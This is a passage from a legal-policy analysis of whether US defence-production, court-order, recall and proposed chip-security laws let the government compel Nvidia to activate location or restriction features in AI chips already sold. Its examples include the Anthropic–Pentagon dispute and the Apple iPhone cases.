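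BIS's rules also let a company reject a rated order for "an item not supplied or for a service not performed". Nvidia can rely on this exception less for location reporting than it once could, because it now supplies Fleet Intelligence and advertises it as a way to verify where chips are. Nvidia doesn't sell a feature that shuts down a customer's chip, so it could reject an order for one.

However, that exception comes from BIS, and it applies only if the Commerce Department doesn't direct otherwise. The statute itself covers anyone the President finds "capable" of performing the order. In March 2020 President Trump invoked the Act to make General Motors build ventilators, which it had never sold. That is the government's best example of an order for a new product, but it is a weak precedent because GM was already working on the project with a ventilator company. GM signed a $489 million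 contract less than two weeks after the order, so no court had to decide whether the order was valid.

Section 4511 lets the President require a company to accept an order "for the purpose of assuring such priority", meaning priority over its other contracts and orders. Nvidia's strongest argument is that an order for a shutdown feature doesn't serve this purpose, because no other customers are waiting for one. The government could reply that Nvidia's engineers are busy and that the government's order should come before their other work. That reply is reasonable if the engineers are working on customers' orders, but Nvidia's own research projects are neither contracts nor orders.

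### The Anthropic dispute

In February 2026 the Defense Department came close to testing how far the Act goes. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI models, had a contract with the department worth up to $200 million. The department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5:01 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it did not, the department threatened to label it a supply-chain risk or use the DPA to obtain the model on the department's terms. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused, saying the threats were contradictory because one treated Claude as a security risk and the other as essential to national security.

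The government could have tried to make Anthropic supply its existing model without the two restrictions. It could argue that this would change only the contract, and that the Act lets the President compel companies to accept contracts. Anthropic could answer that BIS's rules let a seller reject a buyer who won't meet its "regularly established terms of sale", and that its use restrictions were such terms. The government would then rely on Commerce's power to direct otherwise. The outcome would be hard to predict, because the Act bars companies from giving rated orders worse terms but doesn't clearly protect a seller's ordinary terms.

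An order to retrain Claude so that it no longer refused certain tasks would have been harder to defend. Anthropic could argue that it didn't sell such a model and that the government was ordering it to design one. The government could answer that manufacturers often adapt products to military specifications. But they normally do so by agreement, and a duty to fill the government's orders for an existing product first doesn't obviously include a duty to redesign it.

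The department did not use the DPA as it had threatened when the deadline passed. President Trump instead told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain label. Anthropic sued over those measures in March, and a federal judge in San Francisco blocked them later that month. In April, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation under a different procurement law. Neither ruling decided whether the government can use the DPA to force a company to alter its product.

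If Nvidia has finished a reporting feature and already offers it to customers, ordering the company to supply it is similar to ordering Anthropic to supply its existing model. Ordering Nvidia to write firmware that can stop a chip is closer to ordering Anthropic to retrain Claude. The government's case is weaker for chips in one respect, because the Defense Department wanted Claude for its own use, while an activation order would change products that belong to Nvidia's other customers.

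### Allocating computing power

The allocation power, which doesn't depend on a purchase, lets the President allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he considers necessary for national defence. Under BIS's rules, an allocation order can require a company to stop making a product or to use its facilities for a different purpose. The government could try to allocate computing capacity in American data centres and make location reporting a condition of using it.

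*L. P. Steuart & Bro. v. Bowles* (1944) gives this idea some support. The Supreme Court upheld a wartime order that barred a fuel oil dealer in Washington from receiving oil for resale for about a year because the dealer had broken the rationing rules. The dealer argued that Congress had authorized allocation, not punishment, but the Court reasoned that the government could direct scarce oil away from dealers who let it be distributed outside the rationing system. The statute's wording on allocation was almost the same as the DPA's. By analogy, the government could argue that a data centre that can't account for its chips should not receive more of them.

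But the dealer's case arose from a real shortage, and the DPA's allocation power is also meant for shortages. BIS's rules generally reserve that power for times when priority orders can't secure enough supply, or would disrupt supply too badly. A plan covering most American data centres would probably also control the general distribution of chips, and so require the findings about scarcity. AI chips may well be scarce, but the government would have to show that it couldn't get enough of them for defence, not just that it didn't know where other people's chips were.

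The government has rarely used allocation since the Cold War. In April 2020 the federal disaster agency, FEMA, used it to keep some masks and gloves from leaving the country. H.R. 7688 (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would limit controls on a material's general distribution to one year, with a possible extension of 180 days. That limit would make allocation a poor basis for a permanent system of location checks.

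### Demanding information

Section 4555 lets the President demand information by "regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". He can require companies to keep records and submit reports, and can inspect their property, where necessary or appropriate to administer the Act. The power expressly covers studies of whether American industry can support the national defence, so the government doesn't need to suspect anyone of breaking the law.

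BIS has long used this power for industry surveys. In November 2026, BIS and the Pentagon announced a survey of about 500 manufacturing entities on obstacles to 3D printing. Newsroom America lists the survey among its reports on the DPA.

President Joe Biden used the Act to demand information about AI in Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. The order required companies developing the most powerful models to report on their training, security and safety tests. It also required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its location and total computing power. The initial threshold for clusters was a theoretical maximum of $10^{20}$ operations per second, along with very fast internal networking. An H100 can perform roughly $10^{15}$ operations per second at 16-bit precision, so the threshold was equivalent to about

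$$\frac{10^{20}}{10^{15}} = 100{,}000$$

In September 2024 BIS proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports on advanced AI models and large computing clusters. President Trump revoked the executive order behind it in January 2025, before BIS had made the rule final. Critics had objected that a law about defence production didn't authorize continuing supervision of an industry, and the revocation left that objection unresolved.

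Biden's order is a good precedent for requiring a cloud company to report where its chips are. A future order could set a lower threshold and require serial numbers, and the government could send inspectors to check the answers. But the company could answer from its own records without changing a chip. A duty to keep records might lead it to install Fleet Intelligence as the cheapest way to comply, but the company would be choosing the method. Interpreting a power to obtain information as a power to order new firmware would be even harder to justify here than under export law, because moving chips within the country isn't banned, so a location check would have no such ban to enforce.

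By its own terms, section 4555 remains in force for two years after the Act ceases to be in effect, but the Congressional Research Service doesn't list it among the four provisions exempt from expiry. To demand information after a lapse, the government would therefore have to argue that the expiry clause doesn't override this two-year continuation.

### Protection from chip owners' lawsuits

Customers might sue Nvidia for altering their chips, but Section 4557 protects the company from "damages or penalties" for anything that results "directly or indirectly" from complying with an order under the Act. This protection doesn't expire with the Act's main powers, and it applies even if a court later holds the order invalid.

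The protection covers breach of contract. In *Eastern Air Lines v. McDonnell Douglas* (1976), an airline sued an aircraft maker for delivering its jets late during the Vietnam War, and the maker argued that it had put military orders first. A federal appeals court held that the Act could excuse the delays, even where officials had pressed for priority informally rather than through rated orders. If the government ordered Nvidia to slow the Virginia chip and the owner sued over the lost performance, Nvidia would have a good defence.

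The defence covers only compliance, so Nvidia would take a risk if it changed more chips than the order required. It protects against damages and penalties, but doesn't expressly stop an owner from asking a court to block the update. It also doesn't require the government to reimburse Nvidia if the defence fails. In *Hercules Inc. v. United States* (1996), companies that had made the herbicide Agent Orange under rated orders sought reimbursement for their settlement with veterans and their legal costs. The Supreme Court refused, distinguishing a defence against liability from a government promise to cover the cost.

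This protection gives a company a reason to obey even an order it thinks is unlawful. If Nvidia complies and a court later strikes down the order, Nvidia is still protected from damages, whereas refusing could lead to prosecution. A legally doubtful activation order might therefore succeed unless the chip owners challenged it.

### The Virginia chip and the two chips abroad

The DPA gives the government more power over the Virginia chip than export law or IEEPA does. The government can use section 4555 to require the owner to report the chip's location, and it doesn't have to prove any foreign interest or planned export. It also has a plausible case for ordering an existing reporting feature from Nvidia. The main difficulty is that the owner would have to install the update and could object that it doesn't sell that service. That objection is weaker if the Defense Department rents computing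 power from the owner, because the department could then ask for proof of location as part of a service it is buying.

The Act is a poor basis for activating a feature that restricts the Virginia chip. Slowing a civilian chip doesn't give the government any product or service it needs, unless officials are diverting the computing power to defence. In that case, they could order the operator to hand over the capacity, which wouldn't require new firmware. The original Act also included a power to requisition property, which would have been better suited to taking over chips, but Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense.

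For the Malaysia chip, the government could still give Nvidia an order in California, because the company would do the work there. But BIS's priority rules apply to transactions in the United States and its territories, unless an official action specifies otherwise, so they don't ordinarily bind a Malaysian owner. The United States has arrangements with some allies, including Britain and Japan, under which foreign companies can volunteer to give its defence orders priority. Even if Nvidia produced the update, the owner could decline to install it. Section 4557 would protect Nvidia in an American court, but a Malaysian court could ignore it.

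The Act adds least to the government's existing powers when a chip has been diverted. The government could demand Nvidia's sales and support records, which might show where the chip disappeared, but BIS can already get many of these under export law. A rated order could make Nvidia prepare an update for the chip, but would not by itself lift the export rules against servicing smuggled goods. BIS administers both rated orders and export controls, so it could authorize the update at the same time as the order, but the smuggler would still have to install it.

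## Court orders and recall laws that change products already sold

None of the statutes on exports, emergencies or defence production clearly lets the government make a company alter a product it has already sold. The government has come closer in criminal investigations, where it has asked judges to order Apple to write software for a locked iPhone and to authorise the FBI to change settings on privately owned internet routers. Its power is strongest over cars, because Congress passed a law that lets a regulator order manufacturers to fix them after sale.

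### The All Writs Act

The All Writs Act, which dates from 1789, lets federal courts issue writs (formal court orders) that are "necessary or appropriate" in aid of their jurisdiction and "agreeable to the usages and principles of law". Courts use it for practical matters that Congress didn't think to provide for, such as bringing a prisoner to a hearing.

The leading case on using the All Writs Act against a company that has done nothing wrong is *United States v. New York Telephone Co.* (1977). In March 1976 a federal judge found probable cause to believe that people were running an illegal gambling business over two telephones in New York City. The judge let the FBI use pen registers, which record the numbers dialled, for up to 20 days, and ordered the telephone company to help. The company told the FBI which wires to look for, but refused to lease the spare lines that agents needed to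 install the devices out of sight. Agents searched the neighbourhood for four days and found nowhere else to install them without alerting the suspects.

The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the order to help by five votes to four. It held that the Act covers people who "are in a position to frustrate the implementation of a court order", even if they have taken no step to obstruct it, but that courts may not impose unreasonable burdens on them. Judges now ask three questions drawn from the opinion:

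- How close is the company to the matter before the court? The gamblers were using the telephone company's own lines, and it was a regulated utility with a duty to serve the public.
- How heavy is the burden? The company already used pen registers to check bills and detect fraud, the work was minor, and the FBI had to pay for it.
- Does the government need this company's help? The Court saw no other conceivable way to carry out the surveillance.

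### The San Bernardino iPhone

On December 2, 2015, Syed Rizwan Farook and his wife, Tashfeen Malik, killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, and died in a shoot-out with police later that day. The FBI seized Farook's work phone, an iPhone 5C, under a search warrant, and the county health department, which employed Farook and owned the phone, consented to the search. But the phone had a passcode, and Apple's software imposed delays of up to an hour between guesses and could make the data permanently unreadable after ten wrong ones.

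On February 16, 2016, a magistrate judge ordered Apple to help the FBI search a locked iPhone. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Order Compelling Apple, Inc. to Assist Agents in Search* (2016) required Apple to disable the phone's erase function, let the FBI submit passcode guesses electronically and remove the delays that Apple's software added between guesses. The order suggested that Apple do this with a signed software file, coded with the phone's unique identifier so that it would run only on that phone. The file would load into temporary memory and leave the phone's operating system unchanged. Apple could keep the phone on its premises while the FBI submitted guesses remotely, and it had five business days to object that complying would be unreasonably burdensome.

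American courts have probably come closest to issuing an activation order in response to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Ex Parte Application for Order Compelling Apple Inc* (2016). Prosecutors argued that only Apple could help, because iPhones run only software that Apple has signed. They said Apple was closely connected to the case because it had designed the phone and still owned the operating system, which it licensed to customers rather than sold. They also argued that providing code would not be an unreasonable burden for a company that "writes software code as part of its regular business". Prosecutors could make much the same arguments about Nvidia and its firmware.

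Apple estimated that the work would take six to ten engineers two to four weeks, according to MacRumors' *Apple Files Official Motion to Vacate Court Order* (2016). Apple could easily have afforded that, so its better objections concerned the law and the consequences. In its reply brief, Apple (2016) argued that the All Writs Act fills small gaps in court procedure and does not give judges a "roving commission" to make private parties assist the government. It also argued that Congress had declined to require this kind of software, and that the order would violate the First Amendment and due process.

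No court ruled on these arguments. On March 20, two days before the hearing, an outside party showed the FBI a possible way into the phone, and the U.S. Department of Justice (2016) asked the judge to cancel the hearing. In its *Government's Status Report* (2016), filed on March 28, prosecutors reported that they had the data and no longer needed Apple. The judge withdrew the February order on March 29, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. That order is weak precedent because the judge issued it before hearing from Apple and never had to defend it.

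The way the case ended also casts some doubt on the government's claim that it needed Apple. *A Special Inquiry Regarding the Accuracy of FBI Statements* (2018), by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, concluded that the FBI told the truth when it said it couldn't open the phone alone. But the head of one FBI unit began asking outside vendors for help only after a meeting on February 11, and he knew that one of them was already almost 90 per cent of the way to a solution. A judge who remembers this might question the government closely before accepting that only Nvidia can change an Nvidia chip, and an intelligence agency that knew of a flaw in Nvidia's boot process would probably not want to answer.

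### The refusal in Brooklyn

During the California case, a magistrate judge in Brooklyn was considering a request that was easier for Apple to carry out. Drug agents had seized an iPhone 5s from Jun Feng, who later pleaded guilty to a methamphetamine conspiracy, and prosecutors wanted its data to investigate others. The phone ran older software that Apple could bypass without developing anything new, and Apple had helped in at least 70 earlier cases. The judge still refused the request on February 29 in *In re Order Requiring Apple, Inc* (Orenstein, 2016).

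Judge James Orenstein's main reason was that Congress had considered giving the government this power and had not done so. A 1994 law, the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act, requires telephone carriers to be able to carry out wiretaps but exempts "information services", which he thought easily included Apple. Officials and legislators had since discussed extending the law, without success. The government argued that a court could order anything Congress hadn't prohibited. Orenstein objected that this would let a judge grant the executive a power that every member of Congress had just voted against.

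Nvidia could make the same argument about chip-tracking bills that Congress has debated and not passed. The government could fairly reply that bills fail for many reasons, and that Orenstein himself accepted that inaction alone proves little. It could also cite *New York Telephone*. Congress had expressly required companies to help with wiretaps and had not mentioned pen registers, but the U.S. Supreme Court declined to infer that courts couldn't order help with pen registers.

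Orenstein also found that all three questions from *New York Telephone* favoured Apple. Feng had used his own property to commit his crimes, whereas the gamblers had used the telephone company's. Orenstein found that the software licence made no difference, and warned that so many products now contain licensed software that the government's theory would let it compel almost any manufacturer to help watch its customers. He counted the harm to Apple's reputation and the likely stream of further requests as part of the burden. On the question of necessity, prosecutors in another Brooklyn case had told a court that the government had technology for overriding an iPhone's passcode.

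A week later, prosecutors asked the court again for the order Orenstein had refused (U.S. Department of Justice, *The Government's Memorandum of Law in Support of Its Application*, 2016). They dropped the request in April, after someone gave them the passcode. Neither Apple case reached an appeals court, and a magistrate judge's opinion doesn't bind other judges, so the law is still unsettled.

In a smuggling case, Nvidia would be in a weaker position to resist a court order than Apple was. Feng's phone only held evidence of his crime, whereas an illegally exported chip is the subject of the crime, so its designer is more closely connected to the case. Nvidia would also struggle to call location reporting a burden, because it already offers Fleet Intelligence to customers, much as the telephone company already used pen registers. It could object more convincingly to an order to add a feature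 that disables chips, since foreign customers might well switch to another supplier.

### One smuggled batch, not a product line

A judge can use the All Writs Act only to support a power the court already has. In both Apple cases, the order would have supported a warrant to search one particular phone. BIS therefore couldn't ask a judge to order location reporting activated in every H100, because there would be no case covering all of them for the order to support. For the same reason, a judge couldn't issue an order for the Virginia and Malaysia chips as long as nobody suspects a crime involving them.

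Court orders fit a smuggled batch of chips much better. Suppose prosecutors charge a group with trying to smuggle 500 servers that are still in a Texas warehouse, and sales records list the chips' serial numbers. Federal Rule of Criminal Procedure 41 allows search warrants for evidence of a crime and "things otherwise criminally possessed". A judge could issue a warrant for the listed chips and then order Nvidia to sign an update that runs only on them, as the California judge limited Apple's software to one phone.

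However, agents who can reach the chips can seize them. They would want a reporting feature only if they planned to let the shipment continue to see who received it. Rule 41 already lets a judge authorize agents to install a tracking device on property in the district and follow it elsewhere for up to 45 days, with extensions. A location check serves the same purpose, but the judge would have to accept that switching on firmware counts as installing a tracking device.

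The government's legal position is much weaker once the chips are in Shenzhen. An American warrant doesn't ordinarily authorize a search in China, so prosecutors would need another kind of case to justify ordering Nvidia to help. They might use a forfeiture case, in which the government claims ownership of property connected with a crime, because federal courts can hear some of these cases about property abroad. But Nvidia would argue that an update can't be "necessary" if it works only when a smuggler chooses to install it.

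Nvidia could make the code more likely to be installed by putting it in an ordinary driver release and having it activate only on the listed serial numbers. Every customer would then receive software that Nvidia had altered for the government, even if it did nothing on their chips. The California judge avoided that problem by letting Apple keep the phone and the special software on its own premises. An order for a general driver release would be far more burdensome, and the Apple order would no longer be a close precedent.

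### Warrants to change machines remotely

Magistrate judges can normally authorize searches only in their own districts. Since December 2016, Rule 41(b)(6) has also let them authorize remote searches of computers elsewhere if somebody has used technology to conceal which district the computers are in, or if investigators are looking into hacking that has "damaged" computers in five or more districts. Damage includes any impairment of a system's integrity.

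The FBI has used the hacking provision to remove malicious code from innocent owners' machines. Its *Affidavit in Support of an Application Under Rule 41(b)(6)(B)* concerned the KV Botnet, a network of infected home and small-office routers that Chinese state-sponsored hackers used to disguise their traffic. The FBI had found hundreds of these routers in the United States, mostly Cisco and NetGear models too old to receive security updates. The warrant let agents send commands that deleted the malware, cut the routers' connections to the rest of the botnet and made reinfection harder. Agents sent the commands through the malware's own communications system. Officials announced the operation on January 31, 2024, according to Ars Technica's *Chinese malware removed from SOHO routers after FBI issues covert commands* (2024).

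The FBI asked for 14 days to carry out the work and for permission to wait up to 60 days before notifying owners. It described its commands as a "seizure" of the routers, although owners kept their routers and could undo the protective changes by restarting them. It had tested the commands on each affected Cisco and NetGear model, and it limited the operation to routers in the United States.

A second operation, called Masquerade, followed in April 2026. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Conducts Court-Authorized Disruption of DNS Hijacking Network* explains that a Russian military intelligence unit had stolen login details for thousands of TP-Link routers worldwide. The unit changed some routers' settings so that their owners' traffic passed through Russian servers, which captured passwords and emails. With a court's permission, the FBI sent commands that collected evidence,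 restored the proper settings and closed the route the hackers had used. MeriTalk reported that the compromised American routers were in more than 23 states, but that officials didn't disclose their number. Owners could reverse these changes too.

These operations go further than the Apple cases in one respect, because a single warrant covered many machines and the FBI changed them without first asking their owners. But the FBI was removing an intruder and restoring the owners' control of their routers, whereas an activation order would take some control away from the owner. The hacking provision requires a damaged computer, so it wouldn't cover a smuggled chip that works as Nvidia designed it to. The provision on concealed locations seems more likely to apply when a smuggler hides a chip's internet address. But it refers to a concealed "district", which suggests a place in the United States,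 and prosecutors who already believe the chip is in China would have trouble relying on it.

The FBI would also face a technical obstacle that it didn't face with the routers, which it could change by itself. In the KV Botnet case, it used the hackers' own channel and told the judge that it wasn't asking to install software. Activating a feature in an AI chip would probably require installing software, and a warrant doesn't give agents Nvidia's signing key. If Nvidia refused to help, prosecutors would have to ask the judge for another order, under the All Writs Act.

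### Vehicle recalls

Congress has given one regulator express power over products already sold. Under sections 30118 to 30120 of title 49 of the U.S. Code, the Secretary of Transportation, acting through the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, can make a manufacturer fix cars that it no longer owns. The process has four stages:

1. The agency makes an initial decision that a vehicle has a safety defect or doesn't meet a federal safety standard. It must give the manufacturer the information behind the decision and publish a notice.
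2. The manufacturer and any other interested person can argue against the finding. If the agency still finds a defect, it must order the manufacturer to notify owners and provide a remedy.
3. The manufacturer's notice to owners describes the defect, the danger and how to get the free remedy.
4. The manufacturer repairs the vehicle, replaces it or refunds the price less depreciation. The remedy is free unless the first buyer bought the vehicle more than 15 years before the notice or order.

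A manufacturer that discovers a safety defect itself must report it and follow the same steps without waiting for an order. Most recalls begin this way. A manufacturer that defies an order faces civil penalties, and the government can ask a court to enforce the order.

Manufacturers now carry out many recalls by software update. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States after the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration concluded that its Autopilot system didn't do enough to keep drivers attentive. Tesla disagreed with the analysis but agreed to the recall, and sent the cars an update over the internet that added warnings and could suspend a driver's use of automatic steering after repeated misuse. Tesla therefore added a restriction to cars that people had already bought, under pressure from a regulator that could have ordered a remedy.

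In the vehicle recall law, Congress settled for vehicles most of the questions that export law and emergency powers leave open about activating chip features. The manufacturer must carry out the recall and pay for it, even though other people own the vehicles. The agency can order a recall of a whole model at once because it doesn't need a criminal case or a list of suspects. A company that thinks the agency is wrong can present its case before the agency issues the order and again in court.

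Recall law gives the government less power over owners than over manufacturers. A manufacturer must fix a recalled car when the owner brings it in, but federal law doesn't generally require private owners to bring it in. Businesses face stricter rules. Dealers may not sell a new car under recall, and larger rental companies may not rent out a recalled car, until it is repaired. Drivers benefit from safer brakes, but a chip owner gains little from a location check and may prefer to ignore the notice. A similar law for chips would therefore need to place some duty on owners. The rule for rental companies would fit cloud companies well, since they also make money by renting out machines.

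BIS can't use the vehicle recall law, because a data-centre chip isn't a vehicle or a car part. A similar law for chips would need a trigger other than a defect, such as a finding that smugglers are diverting a particular model in large numbers. In a 1975 case about wheels that failed on overloaded pickup trucks, a federal appeals court held that a defect can include failures caused by foreseeable misuse. Smuggling is foreseeable too, but a smuggled chip doesn't fail. Congress would also have to cover exported chips, which the government most wants to track, whereas vehicles built and labelled only for export are exempt from the federal safety standards.

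## What the Chip Security Act would add or change

Congress is close to passing a law on tracking chips, though it has not written one on recalling them. The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require a way to check that exported AI chips have not gone to places like China. It would settle most doubts about whether BIS may demand location checks when a chip crosses a border or changes hands abroad, but it would do much less about a chip that stays where it is.

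### A bill inside the defence bill

Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the earliest version, the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), on May 8. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced a House bill of the same name, H.R. 3447, a week later. He also drafted a version, the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*, for that year's defence authorization bill. The Act was still pending when 2026 began.

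On March 26, 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved H.R. 3447 by 42 votes to none. In a press release on the vote, *UNANIMOUS*, Bill Huizenga's office presented the bill as an answer to smuggling networks and front companies that existing controls had not stopped. The committee replaced the whole text before approving it, according to the bill tracker wtfvote.us (*Chip Security Act*). Huizenga revised the text again and offered it on June 28 as an amendment to the defence bill for 2027 (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026).

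By July, lawmakers were trying to add three export control measures aimed at China to the defence bill, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026). The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines. The third, the Chip Security Act, is the only one mainly about tracking chips after they leave the United States. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the bill. Negotiators then had to agree on a single text.

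Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker whose approval the chip measures needed, and he gave it on December 3. Politico considered this a significant endorsement, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). On December 4, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) cited a Bloomberg report that the final text could come out within days. The Act is not yet law, because both chambers still have to pass the defence bill and the President has to sign it.

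The Act's prospects look good because Congress has passed a defence authorization bill every year for more than half a century, but measures can be dropped from the bill late. In 2025 Nvidia lobbied, with White House backing, to remove a different chip bill from the same annual package. The company is in a weaker position this year. At a Senate hearing on the day Scott gave his approval, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he believed that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

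### From one required feature to a choice of methods

The 2025 Senate bill would give Commerce 180 days from enactment to require location verification on every covered chip before it is exported, reexported or transferred within a foreign country. Within a year, Commerce would also have to study further mechanisms, including ways of checking workloads and "methods to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips, which means restricting their features. Commerce would then have to mandate any further mechanism it found appropriate within two years of finishing the study.

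Huizenga's June amendment would require Commerce to begin with a study and report to Congress within 210 days on which mechanisms it planned to propose. Commerce would have 270 days to publish draft rules and a year to make them final. If the President signed the bill on December 20, 2026, the report would be due in mid-July 2027, the draft rules in mid-September and the final rule by December 20, 2027. Under the Senate bill's timetable, the requirement itself would be due by mid-June 2027.

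The June amendment also changes what Commerce must require. A chip would need a "chip security mechanism" that allows "reliable verification" of whether somebody has illegally diverted it to a destination of concern, meaning a country under a US arms embargo or any other country that Commerce adds. The definition gives these examples:

- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site;
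- periodic statements from an American company, or another organisation that Commerce considers reliable, that all the chips are accounted for;
- a location check through a landmark server, using secure software or firmware;
- any other method that Commerce decides can show, with significant confidence, that nobody has diverted the chip.

The amendment lets requirements vary by region and company, so Commerce could choose audits for one country and location checks for another. An American cloud company with a data centre in Johor could probably satisfy Commerce with signed statements if it kept continuous control of the chips, including their repair and disposal. Commerce could therefore carry out the whole Act without anyone switching on a dormant feature.

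The main duty has also become looser. Under the March committee text that Rehman quotes, Commerce had to require verification "to the maximum extent practicable". Under the June amendment, Commerce must require it only as far as is consistent with its own recommendations to Congress, so a cautious department could limit its own duty.

| | Senate bill, May 2025 | House amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
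| Deadline for the main requirement | 180 days | One year |
| What a chip needs | Location verification | Any approved way to check for illegal diversion |
| When the requirement applies | "Before" export, reexport or in-country transfer | To a chip "that is" exported, reexported or transferred in-country |
| Further mechanisms | Commerce must require those it finds appropriate | Commerce may require those it finds appropriate |
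| Study of modifying illicitly acquired chips | Listed | Not listed |
| Who must supply information | Holders of export licences or other authorizations | Designers, manufacturers, sellers and others |
| Kill switches | Not mentioned | Commerce has no duty to require them |

Faisal describes the measure now in the defence package as requiring "location tracking or inventory monitoring". That sounds more like the June amendment than the Senate bill, but negotiators may have changed the wording since then.

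### Chips that are already abroad

The Senate bill's main requirement can't apply to the original export of a chip sold in 2024, because the feature must be added "before" export and that export has already happened. The June amendment leaves slightly more room for interpretation. It covers any product "that is exported", and the government could argue that a chip in Malaysia is an exported product and so needs a mechanism now.

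That argument would probably fail. In *Carr v. United States* (2010), the Supreme Court held that a criminal law about a sex offender who "travels" between states did not cover travel before the law took effect, partly because Congress had used the present tense. Huizenga's amendment also uses the past tense elsewhere, where it gives Commerce a power over chips that somebody "has" exported. A court would likely assume that the drafters chose each tense deliberately.

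The June amendment does more than the Senate bill for chips exported after the rule takes effect. A seller could satisfy the Senate bill by fitting a location check before shipment, and the bill doesn't expressly require anyone to keep it working afterwards. The June amendment requires a mechanism to secure the chip, and periodic audits make sense only if that duty continues after delivery. Commerce could reasonably write a rule that requires buyers to keep location reporting switched on for as long as they own the chip. But any enhanced mechanism that Commerce requires later would apply only "at the time" of an export, reexport or in-country transfer. A chip sold in 2028 would not need a feature that Commerce made compulsory in 2030 unless the chip later moved to another country or changed hands or use.

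#### Resales and new uses

Both versions also cover later reexports and in-country transfers, which is how they most clearly reach older chips. If the owner of the Malaysia chip sold it to another Malaysian company in 2028, or put it to a new end use, the chip would need an approved mechanism no matter when it first left the United States.

BIS can already attach conditions to many of these transfers, because they have needed a licence since November 19, 2026. The Act would require it to do so. The Act would also cover transfers in countries where BIS requires no licence, since neither version limits the main requirement to licensed transactions.

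A used-chip seller can't write or sign Nvidia's firmware, so someone else has to make the update available. Neither version of the bill directly specifies who. Both direct Commerce to require that the chip have a mechanism, and the June amendment calls for public comment on guidance about which "categories of persons" must comply. The amendment indicates that companies that manufacture chips, such as Nvidia's suppliers in Taiwan, are not meant to be covered unless they also design them. Designers therefore appear to be covered.

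Commerce could use this opening to require Nvidia to release a location update for its older models, so that owners could install it before reselling their chips. That is probably as close as the Act comes to an activation order. Nvidia could object that its duty should cover only the chips it exports itself, and the text doesn't clearly settle whether it does. Even if Commerce won, an owner who never sold the chip or changed its use would not have to install the update.

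The rule might also make some chips harder to find. A company with 3,000 unmonitored chips could avoid the requirement by keeping them. An honest company that wanted to sell them would have to install the update or arrange audits, but a smuggler would ignore the requirement.

#### Verifying chips and demanding information

Under both versions, Commerce may "verify, in a manner the Secretary determines appropriate", the ownership and location of a chip that has been exported. The past tense helps the government here, because the power plainly seems to reach a chip that left the country in 2024 and hasn't moved since. The provision also mentions location explicitly, which ECRA's general clauses don't.

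The government could argue that if the Secretary may choose the manner, the Secretary may choose a location check and order Nvidia to activate it. The power doesn't fit that use well, because it lets the Secretary verify but doesn't mention making anyone else build or install the means. Two lines later, the Act gives Commerce power to "require" people to supply information, so the drafters knew how to impose a duty on a company. The Secretary may also use the verification power only to carry out the part of the Act that deals with exports and transfers. The power would still strengthen the government's argument under ECRA, because Nvidia could no longer say that Congress had never considered checks on chips after delivery.

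Under the Senate bill, the duty to supply information falls on companies with a licence or other authorization to export or transfer chips. The June amendment extends it to anyone involved in the design, manufacture, sale, physical security, oversight or distribution of a chip "being exported", reexported or transferred to a foreign country. They would have to give Commerce the information it needs for a record of each chip's location and current user. The Congressional Budget Office counted this duty as a small mandate on companies that need no licence.

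Nvidia could argue that "being exported" limits the duty to chips now on their way abroad. The government could answer that the "product" is the chip model, so as long as Nvidia exports H200s, it must provide information about all H200s. The government's reading fits the purpose of the record better, since a record of only the chips in transit would be of little use. Under either reading, Nvidia would have to hand over relevant data that it already collects through Fleet Intelligence. Requiring Nvidia to collect new data from chips owned by others would need a much broader reading of "provide".

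The 2025 Senate bill's reporting requirement reaches further back than the June amendment's. A company that "has received" an export licence would have to report credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or had been tampered with. That could cover chips shipped under licence years ago, though not the many that went to Malaysia when no licence was necessary. The June amendment only permits Commerce to adopt a reporting rule. The rule would apply when a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip was not in a destination of concern, after a reasonable time for repairs. Reports would therefore be required even when a chip simply stopped responding, which is useful against smugglers, but only for chips that have a mechanism.

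#### The Virginia chip and hardware changes

The June amendment has a clause specifying that it does not direct Commerce to apply any requirement to chips in the United States. The Senate bill has no such clause, but its main requirement covers only exports and foreign transfers. Neither version helps the government activate a feature in the Virginia chip while it stays there.

Under another clause, the June amendment does not direct Commerce to mandate a location check that needs physical changes to a chip. This makes a software or firmware check the likely choice for new chips, and a similar update might work on older chips of the same model. It also makes stronger retrofits, such as tamper-proof enclosures, less likely.

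### Whether the Act forbids kill switches

A kill switch lets someone stop a chip remotely, and a geofencing mechanism stops or limits a chip outside a permitted area. Supporters of the Act have responded to fears about kill switches and geofencing by claiming that the bill forbids both.

Read literally, the kill-switch clause in the June amendment means only that the Act does not oblige Commerce to require a kill switch. The clause begins "Nothing in this section may be construed to direct the Secretary to", which applies to six items. The first is to require mechanisms that "may hinder the capability or functionality" of a chip, such as kill switches and geofencing, or that would meaningfully undermine its cybersecurity. A ban would normally use words such as "the Secretary may not require".

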